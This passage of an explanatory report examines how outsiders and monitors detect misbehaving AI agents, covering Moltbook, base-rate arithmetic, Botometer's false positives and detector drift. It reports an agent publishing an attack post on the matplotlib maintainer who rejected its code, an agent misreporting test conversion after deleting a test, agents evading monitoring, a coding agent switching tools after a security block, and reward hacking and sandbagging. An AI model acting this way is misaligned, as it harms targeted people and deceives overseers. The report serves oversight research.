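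The ideas in agents' posts can also come from the platform, rather than from the operator or the agent. Moltbook's instruction files tell agents what to do at each heartbeat, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to them. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist they were running. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. Li found that agents' talk of "my human", one of the six viral themes, matched wording in the platform's instructions.

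Regular timing is decent evidence that a scheduler is running, but it doesn't show whether the scheduler starts an AI model or a simple script. Irregular timing is weak evidence of a person, because the timing of an agent that responds to other users will follow theirs.

Security experts doubt for other reasons that timing can identify agents. Bollinger and colleagues asked three of their 14 interviewees about it, and all three were sceptical. One recalled that attackers had learned to randomise their timing after defenders began looking for overly even intervals. Another expected an AI system acting outside human control to keep to human working hours. The third thought an agent with no deadline might have nothing to disguise, since it could work through a large task in ordinary steps at an ordinary pace.

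### Content and links between accounts

The same three experts agreed that output is the most reliable way to tell an autonomous AI system from a person using one. Of the traces in the study's catalogue, they favoured excessive thoroughness and skill out of proportion to the goal. To disguise code, a human attacker might scramble one function and rename a few variables, while an AI system might scramble the entire codebase because it can easily do the extra work. One expert added that human attackers often buy stolen passwords from criminal markets, so an attack with no trace of such a purchase might also be suspicious.

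These suggestions are plausible, and outsiders can at least look for them in published material. But they come from three people who were thinking mainly about cyberattacks and had no confirmed cases to learn from. An outside observer, unlike a company investigating its own systems, also has difficulty finding out what task an agent was given, and without knowing the task can't judge whether the agent did more than it required. For example, the result would be the same whether the operator asked for the whole codebase to be scrambled or the agent went too far.

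Another interviewee, a software engineer, called it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by technical traces, because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people. The engineer advised treating agents like human actors and watching for them with the same security practices. This is sensible for a company defending its own network, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether AI agents are getting out of control, since that depends on knowing which harmful acts agents committed.

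Writing style is another kind of content evidence. Text from language models often has recognizable features, such as heavy use of headings, lists and em dashes, and Bollinger and colleagues mention misplaced emojis in automated system checks. These features suggest that a model wrote the text, but they don't show that an agent posted it, because a person can paste a chatbot's output into a wiki.

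Links between accounts can reveal coordination that isn't visible from any single account. On Moltbook, Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Similar names were another clue. In Li's early data, 31% of the agents belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name and different endings, such as a number.

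Anyone could have spotted these patterns, because the comments, names and times were public. The patterns are good evidence that the four accounts were working together, and Li at first attributes them to a single human controller. But Li also considers several operators or a deliberate mix of templates, because the accounts' comments varied more than those of typical accounts. Either agents or scripts could produce this coordination. A simple program could work down a list of posts and add a comment from each account in turn, and a 12-second delay would not be unusual.

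### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A case from February 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn from these kinds of evidence when an agent leaves an unusually full record. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code.

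On 12 February, Willison (2026) judged that the code was clearly AI-generated. The account's profile also had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emojis, which suggested OpenClaw because its users favour crustacean themes. This was reasonable evidence that an agent was involved, though a person could have copied the emojis.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh gathered the account's public activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls this timing good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but says it was still unclear whether its operator had directed the attack. A person would struggle to type for 59 hours, but could send an agent one instruction in a few seconds. Shambaugh also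 sorted the activity by time of day and concluded that the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to them.

The operator came forward anonymously later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator said most of their messages to the agent were short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. After hearing about the negative reaction, they told the agent to "act more professional".

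The operator's statement is unclear about whether they told the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile, which is the most important point. They deny it, but then write "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, and Shambaugh reads the statement as a denial. Outsiders cannot check whether the denial is true. The operator showed control of the agent's blog by publishing there, which is good evidence that they ran the agent but not that their story is true. Shambaugh had only GitHub's public activity logs. Even the AI companies would have had trouble reconstructing events, because the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

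The agent's personality file, which the operator also shared, makes it harder to tell what role the human played. It includes the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with an invitation for the agent to edit the file. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others resemble AI writing. The operator said they did not know when the two quoted instructions had appeared. The operator may have created a combative character without asking for this attack, or the agent may have made itself more combative over time.

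Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for autonomy was the speed of the research and writing, the agent's later apology, and the contrast between its prose and the operator's. But he noted that the operator was anonymous, had waited six days and could have invented the whole account. These odds are the judgement of one well-informed person, who was also the target of the attack.

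Some of the evidence for the 5% came from Moltbook. Shambaugh cited an early study from Tsinghua University, where Li works, as estimating that 54% of activity on the site came from people pretending to be bots. But Li's 54.8% was the share of accounts that posted at irregular intervals, among those with at least five posts. It did not measure how much of the site's activity came from people, and a person who prompts an agent is not necessarily pretending to be one.

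## Base rates and false alarms

Scott Shambaugh already knew which account to investigate, but someone searching a large set of records for misbehaving agents usually has no suspect, and almost everything in the records is innocent. False alarms can then outnumber true ones by far more than in the example of 1,000 wiki edits.

Suppose agents run 10 million sessions a day (a session is one agent's work on one task), and 1 session in 100,000 involves misbehaviour. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks every session. It flags 95 of the 100 misbehaving sessions and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones. Only 95 of the day's 100,094 alarms are true, a precision of just under 0.1%. A reviewer checking alarms in random order would go through about 1,050 for each real case, on average.

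These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real base rate. But most alarms will be false whenever the false positive rate is well above the base rate.

### Bayes' rule

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Among N sessions, bN involve misbehaviour, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are innocent, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. In the formula for precision, N cancels:

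precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to a detector. Better recall would barely improve precision in the example. A detector that caught all 100 cases would still have a precision of about 0.1%, because the 99,999 false alarms would remain.

For half of the alarms to be true, true and false alarms must be equally common, so rb = f(1 − b). Solving for the false positive rate gives

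f = rb / (1 − b) = 0.95 × 0.00001 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.0000095,

or about 1 in 105,000. The detector would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of more than 1,000. Even confirming that it had done so would be hard. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to run the detector on about 300,000 sessions known to be innocent and see no false alarms at all.

Bayes' rule also has an odds form, which is easier to use when evidence arrives in pieces. The odds of misbehaviour are the probability of misbehaviour divided by the probability of innocence. Then

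posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For an alarm, it is r / f = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The prior odds are 1 to 99,999, so the posterior odds are 95 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,053. The alarm is fairly strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 95, but the session is still almost certainly innocent.

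The base rate depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them. Severe cases of misrepresenting success were about as common. In one session an agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. A break-in at a government website is presumably much rarer. The same detector would perform very differently on the two problems:

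| Base rate | True alarms per 10 million sessions | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 190,000 | 98,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 99,999 | 0.09% |

A developer could truthfully report that two thirds of a detector's alarms were correct, while someone using the same detector to look for something rarer could find that almost none were.

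### Axelsson and intrusion detection

The argument is familiar in computer security, where intrusion detection systems watch computers and networks for break-ins. In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. In a 1999 version of the paper, Axelsson presented this as contrary to what people in the field had thought.

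Axelsson illustrates the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result.

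The arithmetic is undisputed, but people can dispute its inputs, especially whether a false positive rate measured on one population will hold on another. Researchers who looked for bots on Twitter argued about this for a long time.

### The dispute over Botometer

Many social scientists collected accounts that followed a politician or discussed a topic, ran them through Botometer, chose a threshold and reported the flagged share as the share of bots. Keller and Klinger, for example, reported that social bots made up 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties during the 2017 election campaign.

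Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that should have been easy to classify: 1,018 accounts of American and German politicians, 955 bots (most of which openly declared themselves) and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. They collected scores every day for three months in 2019, then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to imitate Twitter as a whole.

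At Keller and Klinger's threshold, precision was 59% and recall was 20%. On a set that combined German politicians with mostly English-language bots, precision was only 24% and recall was 10%. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser made bots rarer, the AUC for all the accounts stayed at a respectable 0.85, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

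The 59% implies a false positive rate of only about 2.5%, but with the same error rates and 1% bots instead of 15%, precision would have been about 8%. The 15% is itself doubtful. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that it came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody had checked the flagged accounts by hand.

Over the three months, the scores of 27% of the newer bots and 7% of the German politicians also crossed the threshold at least once, so a researcher could get a different result by running the same study on another day.

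Gallwitz and Kreil examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in real use. They repeated Keller and Klinger's method in May 2019 and got a bot share of 51.8%, five times the original figure, with no obvious reason for the increase. They then inspected by hand every 2,500th account from their list of 270,572 supposed bots, 109 in all, and found that none was a bot. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, which was apparently enough for a high score.

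They also obtained the list used in Dunn and colleagues' study of vaccine tweets, which had counted 197,971 accounts as bots. Of the 121 accounts they could examine, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. Their owners included a pediatrician, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some automation, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs, but none spread anti-vaccine claims.

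This is strong evidence that these bot counts were badly wrong, but it doesn't support everything Gallwitz and Kreil conclude. Their best guess is that no social bots followed the German parties, but finding none in a sample of 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 2.7% of all flagged accounts, or some 7,300, being bots. They also did not check the accounts that Botometer had classified as human. In the vaccine sample, 11 of the original 132 flagged accounts had disappeared, and Twitter may have removed some of them for being bots. Even if all 11 were bots, only 16 of the 132 (12%) would have been automated.

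Gallwitz and Kreil also have a theoretical objection, that counting flagged accounts to find out how common bots are is circular. The best threshold depends on how common bots are, and by moving the threshold a researcher can produce almost any answer. This is right about raw counts. But a researcher who knew the detector's error rates could correct for them. If q is the share of accounts flagged, then q = rb + f(1 − b), and so

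b = (q − f) / (r − f).

No single value of f would have corrected Botometer's counts for every group, because its error rate varied so much between groups. At the usual threshold, it misclassified 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019, possibly because its developers had added them to the training data in between. In May 2019 it also misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

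In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Botometer's developers (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) replied to an early version of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's paper. They conceded that the tool made mistakes and presented a new version meant to reduce them, mainly by catching more unfamiliar kinds of bot. But they argued that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had probably overestimated the false positive rate by treating every politician's account as human. Media teams often run these accounts and use scheduling tools, so some accounts counted as false alarms might really have been automated. They added that leaving out suspended accounts could have made precision and recall look worse than they were.

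Automation explains very little of the error on politicians' accounts, although some of them do use it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above the threshold and found automation in only one account, where the politician's Facebook posts also went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had been inactive.

The new version did not remove the base-rate problem either. On a combined test set of accounts from outside its training data, just over half of them bots, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues report a recall of 86% and a precision of 70%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 39% of the human accounts. With 15% bots, its precision would have been about 28%. (A higher threshold would have raised precision at the cost of recall, and the version released to the public had more training data.)

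The criticism of studies that reported Botometer's flags as a count of bots without checking them still holds. *Bot, or not?* (2021) also supports it, having applied three detection methods to 122,884 Twitter users and found that the estimated number of bots depended strongly on the method. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still thought Botometer could be useful as one step in an investigation that included a person looking at each account.

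The dispute over politicians was also about what Botometer was meant to detect, since a scheduled tweet from a senator's office is automated but not malicious.

### Ordinary agents that look like attackers

Coding agents have created the same ambiguity in computer security. The security company Sophos analysed a week of alerts from June 2026 in which AI coding agents on customers' Windows machines had set off rules its engineers wrote to catch attackers. According to Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the hits that led to a block, and rules against running suspicious programs for 28.8%.

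Much of the activity had an innocent explanation. A popular add-on for coding agents decrypts saved browser data so the agent can operate a browser, which is also what a password thief would do. OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a tool that attackers favour, and when the security software blocked it, Codex switched to a second such tool. Sophos notes that trying another tool after being blocked used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

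In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio has fallen. Suppose half of all attackers switch tools after a block, and 1 in 10,000 innocent machines does the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.0001 = 5,000. If coding agents raise the innocent figure to 1 in 100, the ratio drops to 50 and the detector gets worse, even though attackers behave as before.

Sophos reports shares of alerts but not the number of alerts or machines running agents, so its data can't show how often a legitimate agent sets off a rule. It also doesn't treat every alert as a mistake. One agent tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not tell why. Sophos argues that some of these rules should keep firing, because dumping stored passwords is risky whoever does it. That makes sense for a company protecting its customers, but for someone counting misbehaving agents, an alert about a risky action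 the user had asked for would still be a false alarm.

### AI models that audit agents' logs

Some newer detectors are AI models that read the full record of an agent's work. To test them, METR (2025) assembled 10,919 agent transcripts, including examples of reward hacking (exploiting a task or its scoring in an unintended way) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). At a false positive rate of 5%, the best detectors caught 80% to 90% of the true cases.

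*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* appears to summarise the same study. It reports that auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking and raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

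That ratio is a precision of 40%, far better than in the example of 10 million sessions, but it depends on the assumed base rate. With a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%, which give a likelihood ratio of 19.6, precision is 40% only when about 3.3% of the logs contain misbehaviour. If only 1 log in 100,000 did, the same auditor would raise about 5,100 false alarms for each true one.

METR's collection can't be used to estimate the base rate. METR staff found the natural examples through keyword searches and suspicious scores, and METR warns that the frequency of its labels does not reflect how often agents misbehave. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had instructed to sandbag, and these examples are often obvious. The collection also has only 1,014 innocent transcripts that a person has reviewed, which is enough to measure a false positive rate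 of 5% but far too few to confirm one of 1 in 100,000.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but could be extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Their conclusion about estimation is plausible for behaviour as common as Zhang's 2%, but fails for rare behaviour. In the example of 10 million sessions, the detector flagged 1.00094% of them. An analyst who knew that the false positive rate was exactly 1% could use the formula for b to recover the correct figure of 100 misbehaving sessions. If the analyst believed that the rate was 0.99%, an error of one hundredth of a percentage point, the same formula would give about 1,160 sessions, nearly twelve times the true number.

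A monitor's false positive rate also depends on how often innocent agents fail at their tasks. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for agents that honestly succeed and agents that honestly fail, since a failed attempt can resemble a cheat. One of its criteria for a good monitor is that it flags no more than 20% of honest failures. If a monitor flagged 20% of honest failures and 1% of honest successes, its overall false positive rate would be 2.9% when a tenth of innocent sessions failed and 10.5% when half did. A monitor tested on easy tasks could therefore raise several times as many false alarms on hard ones.

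All of these auditors see much more than an outside observer. They read the agent's actions in order and, where available, its reasoning. METR found that reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, because the cheating was visible in the agent's code. Somebody reading DseWiki had neither the reasoning nor the code, so they should have expected a lower likelihood ratio from the same agent's public edits.

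### Narrowing the search and reviewing in stages

An observer can raise precision by searching a smaller population in which misbehaviour is more common. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million sessions write something to an outside website, and that these include 80 of the 100 misbehaving ones. The base rate among them is 1 in 1,250. The same detector raises 76 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so precision rises from 0.1% to about 7%. However, the observer misses the other 20 misbehaving sessions because the detector never runs on them.

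This calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays at 1% in the smaller population. The rate could be higher, because an agent that writes to an outside website for good reason looks more like a misbehaving agent than an agent that summarises a document does. At 5%, there would be about 5,000 false alarms and precision would be 1.5%.

People can then review what the detector flags. AI companies already do this with the agents they use for internal work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI monitors flag suspicious transcripts after the fact and human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning. Suppose reviewers in the example recognise 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirm 2% of the false ones. They would confirm 68 real cases and 20 false ones that day, a precision of 77%.

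Review takes a lot of labor, however, and narrowing the search first makes it practical. At ten minutes per alarm, about 22 people could review the 1,075 alarms from the narrowed search in an eight-hour day, while the original 100,094 would take more than 2,000 people. Each stage also loses some true cases, so the combined recall is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 68%.

Reviewers need evidence that the detector did not have. A company's reviewer can open the full transcript or ask the employee who started the session. An outsider who only rereads the flagged wiki edit will mostly repeat the detector's result, so they need other evidence, such as server logs from the site's owner. Outsiders also need higher precision before acting, because publicly accusing a company over a false alarm may harm it, whereas a company can quietly check a thousand innocent sessions of its own.

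### Combining signals

Several weak signals can together make a strong case. If they are independent, meaning that among misbehaving sessions one signal says nothing about whether another will appear, and likewise among innocent ones, their likelihood ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃.

Three independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 50 each have a combined ratio of 125,000. Starting from a base rate of 1 in 100,000, together they raise the probability of misbehavior to about 56%, while any one alone would raise it to only 0.05%.

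Sophos' data includes two behaviours that could be combined as signals: reading saved browser credentials and switching tools after a block. If each appears in half of misbehaving sessions and 1% of innocent ones, each has a likelihood ratio of 50. If they are also independent, 25 of the 100 misbehaving sessions and about 1,000 of the innocent ones will show both, so a session with both signals has a 2.4% chance of being misbehaviour. This calculation assumes independence, but real signals are seldom independent.

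Now suppose that half of the innocent sessions with the first signal also have the second, because both are common when a user asks an agent to operate a browser. About 50,000 innocent sessions will show both signals. The chance of misbehaviour in a session with both is 0.05%, the same as with the first signal alone, because the second is equally likely (50%) in guilty and innocent sessions that have the first. An observer who multiplied 50 by 50, as if the signals were independent, would overestimate the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of about 50.

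The correct calculation uses the likelihood ratio of each new signal given the ones already seen:

LR₂ given S₁ = P(S₂ | S₁, misbehaviour) / P(S₂ | S₁, innocence).

Estimating this requires labelled cases in which both signals appear, and there are hardly any for public traces of agents. A practical substitute is to ask whether one innocent cause could have produced all the evidence. For example, a prankster with a script could have written a thousand wiki signatures that mention OpenAI, so they are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence about who ran the agents.

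Reviewers can share errors too. METR relied on AI models to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. In a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically" took on the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If that agent had wrongly described its conduct as authorised, the model could easily accept the claim in both a first and a second review, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either was right.

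Links between sessions can also help an observer. Stein, Brown and colleagues note in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some violations become visible only when an auditor reads many agents' records together. Suppose that the 95 true alarms in the example all concern one obscure wiki, while the 99,999 false ones are spread over 50,000 other websites, about two per site. An observer who counted alarms by site would notice the wiki at once, even though 99.9% of the alarms were false. But false alarms can cluster too. If thousands of people install the same browser add-on for their coding agents, it may trigger the same rule on all their machines, and those alarms could look very much like a coordinated attack.

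## Why detectors lose accuracy on new kinds of agents

A detector can do much worse on agents that did not exist, or that nobody had collected examples of, when its developers trained it. The precision calculations for 10 million sessions do not account for this, because they used fixed values for recall and false positive rate, which researchers measure on the examples they have.

### Three causes

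A detector estimates the probability of a label, such as "agent", given features such as typing speed and choice of words. It can be wrong on new cases because the population has changed, the relation between features and labels has changed, or the training examples were never representative.

A detector can lose accuracy when the mix of agents changes. Wang and colleagues found that some browsing agents paste text into forms while others press keys. Suppose no person types the way these agents do, but a detector catches 99% of the agents that paste and only 60% of those that type, because it was trained on few that type. If 90% of agents paste, its recall is about 95%. If typing agents become popular and only 30% paste, recall falls to about 72%, although each agent behaves as before. P(x) has changed, but P(y | x) has not. A change of instructions can have a similar effect. When Wang and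 colleagues instructed agents to type rather than paste in one task, Claude switched from filling in fields directly to pressing keys less than a millisecond apart.

When P(y | x) itself changes, the same evidence means something different. Suppose a new model release makes an agent reply more slowly and drop the headings and em dashes typical of the old version. A slow, plainly written post used to come almost certainly from a person, but now it might come from an agent. This has already happened to tool-switching, the former sign of a live attacker that Sophos described. Agents can also change during a study. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the two open-source agents they tested but could not control updates to the commercial ones, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during their experiments.

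Unrepresentative training examples cause errors even if nothing changes after training. A classifier trained on DseWiki's edits might rely on words such as "URGENT" and "CONFIRMED", which suited agents rushing through timed lookup tasks. It would probably miss an agent doing a different job, even on the day the classifier was finished.

Drift is change in the things being classified that makes a detector built on older examples less accurate. It covers the first two causes but not the third. New examples can correct for drift, but if researchers collect them in the same narrow way, the new detector will fail on the same cases. A drop in accuracy often has several causes. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) lists differences in bot populations, topics, platforms and collection methods, and some bot operators also change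 their behaviour on purpose.

### Leaving one botnet out

A study of Twitter bots shows how much accuracy detectors can lose. *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) assembled more than 1.5 million bot accounts of about 20 kinds. One botnet (a group of bots under common control) tweeted only quotes from Star Wars novels, while other accounts spammed job offers or posed as followers for paying customers. The study capped each kind at 30,000 accounts, leaving about 105,000 bots, and added 105,000 accounts that probably belonged to people. The best of several classifiers trained on 70% of these accounts was 97.8% accurate on the rest.

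In a random split like this, nearly every kind of bot in the test data also appears in the training data. The LOBO test, short for "leave one botnet out", removes that advantage:

1. Sample 500 accounts from each class of bot that is large enough, and an equal total number of human accounts.
2. Choose one class as the target and remove all its accounts from the training data.
3. Train a classifier on the remaining bots and the people.
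4. Run it on the target class and record the share of accounts it flags as bots.
5. Repeat with new random samples, 100 times for each class.

On average, the classifier flagged only 57.5% of the bots in the class left out of its training, though the rate varied widely. It caught 98% of the Bursty Bots, which lured users to blacklisted websites, but 2% of one group of job-offer spammers and 0.7% of one group of "social spambots", which imitate ordinary users. How well a detector handles a new class seems to depend on whether it has trained on something similar.

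These percentages measure recall, because the target class contains only bots, so a detector that flagged every account would score 100%. Recall alone therefore can't show whether a detector does better than random guessing, although Echeverría and colleagues describe a similar average from an earlier run as almost as bad as guessing. Their comparison of the 57.5% with 94.3% for a classifier trained on every class probably overstates the loss, because the second figure barely varies from class to class and so looks like accuracy on the whole test set rather than on the target class.

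A fairer comparison comes from another of their experiments, which moved accounts from the target class into the training data a few at a time. Recall on the rest of the class changed as follows:

| Target class | No examples | 16 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star Wars bots | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Social spambots (one group) | 1% | 87% | 98% |
| Job-offer spammers (one group) | 4% | 95% | 99.5% |
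| Traditional spambots (one group) | 2% | 26% | 82% |
| Bots caught by decoy accounts | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Average of all 13 classes tested | 58% | 79% | 92% |

The loss of accuracy is still large, but for some classes a few confirmed examples restore most of it. A single well-documented episode could therefore make similar ones much easier to find, though it would not always help. Sixteen examples made no difference for one group of bots, which had been caught by decoy accounts and closely resembled real users.

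### Testing across datasets

In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019), Yang, Varol and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each Twitter dataset and tested it on the others. No classifier did well on all the other datasets. Some AUCs were below 0.5, meaning the classifier tended to rank people as more bot-like than bots. Yang and colleagues later reprinted the full results in *Social Bots* to show how accuracy falls on unfamiliar accounts.

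The 2019 study found no clear relation between how easily other classifiers told bots from humans in a dataset and how well a classifier trained on that dataset performed on others. More training data did not always help. The researchers tried 247 combinations of eight training datasets and picked one that used only five. The table compares the AUC of the classifier trained on those five with the AUCs of a classifier trained on all eight and of Botometer, which used the same eight datasets but many more features.

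| Test data | Botometer | Five chosen datasets | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parts of the training data, held back in turn | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Self-declared bots and verified users | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Accounts that discussed the 2018 US midterms | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Accounts sampled from Twitter's public stream | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Accounts that retweeted Italian tweets | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

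A reader couldn't predict the bottom two rows from the top row alone. The results in the middle column are also slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the five datasets partly by how well the resulting classifier did on the four unfamiliar test sets.

The threshold that gave the chosen classifier its highest F1 also changed, from 0.48 on familiar data to 0.32 on unfamiliar data. Even at the new threshold, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.77. A user who kept the old threshold would have had an even lower F1, and would have needed labelled examples of the new accounts to know to change it.

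### What the high scores measured

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They replaced complex classifiers with short decision trees of at most four yes-or-no questions about an account. On one of the most widely used datasets, a single question was enough for 98% accuracy.

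Checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" helped identify the human accounts in one dataset, because they came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. A classifier could score almost perfectly on that dataset by recognising people who had tweeted about earthquakes. In another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, within five percentage points of the best published result, because the people who built the dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

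Hays and colleagues trained a classifier on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people it classified correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on familiar data, but between 0.52 and 0.57 on the left-out dataset in six of ten cases. The three best results, from 0.77 to 0.84, were for datasets that shared accounts with the training data or came from researchers who used similar methods.

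This test used only three or four basic features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets, so a detector with more features might have done better. The datasets also came out over nearly a decade, so some of the loss could reflect real changes in bots. But tweeting about earthquakes was never a general difference between people and bots. For at least some of these datasets, the high scores came largely from how researchers had collected the accounts.

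### Tests on AI agents

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to LOBO on AI agents. They trained four classifiers to separate people from simple bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. A basic neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, a more elaborate one 34.5%, and a random forest (which combines the outputs of many decision trees) 30.0%. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, misclassified none.

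The choice of algorithm alone changed the miss rate on an unfamiliar class from 0% to 39%. Choudhary and colleagues blame the missing "agent" label for the failures, but that can't be the whole explanation, because XGBoost had the same two labels and caught every session. They consider XGBoost's success brittle because it relied on side effects of browser automation, such as missing scroll events.

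When Choudhary and colleagues added Claude's sessions to the training data as a third class, the classifiers identified agents perfectly in all 30 runs. But these runs tested only an agent the classifiers had already trained on. The three classes also came from different sources. The people were solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) for a public dataset, the agent was doing ten web tasks such as filling in forms, and a program generated the bot sessions from assumed statistics. The classifiers still identified agents perfectly after the researchers removed features tied to the tasks, such as typing speed. This rules out the most obvious shortcut, but the classifiers could still have relied on differences in how the sources recorded mouse movements.

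In FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues removed much, but not all, of this problem by giving people and agents the same tasks on the same website. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reanalysed the FP-Agent data with a simple classifier. Its AUC was 0.980 on browser configurations absent from the training data, but 0.618 on entirely new devices. The seven agents had run on only seven devices, so much of the higher score probably came from recognising the devices.

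Researchers have little data on social media bots driven by language models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) presents a detector for such bots and tests it on Fox8-23 and BotSim-24, two datasets made for the purpose. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) still trains most of its detectors on Twitter datasets from 2011, 2017 and 2020, then applies them unchanged to bots in a new experiment. It also tests language models as detectors, giving them a few labelled accounts in the prompt instead of training them. These models had an F1 of only 0.52 to 0.67 on the three old datasets, but they were versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and current models may do much better.

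### How far the remedies go

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues based their 2020 rebuild of Botometer on the observation that people looked fairly similar across datasets while bots did not. For example, frequent adjectives helped identify traditional spambots, while fake followers stood out by their ratio of accounts followed to followers. A single classifier trained on all types of bots together tends to favour the features of the largest groups.

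Their alternative is an ensemble, a set of classifiers that produce a joint result. A general classifier gives each account a bot score s₀, and specialised classifiers for spammers, fake followers and other kinds of bot give it scores s₁, s₂ and so on. The ensemble then picks the largest of 1 − s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If 1 − s₀ is the largest, the account probably belongs to a person. Otherwise, it is probably the kind of bot with the highest score.

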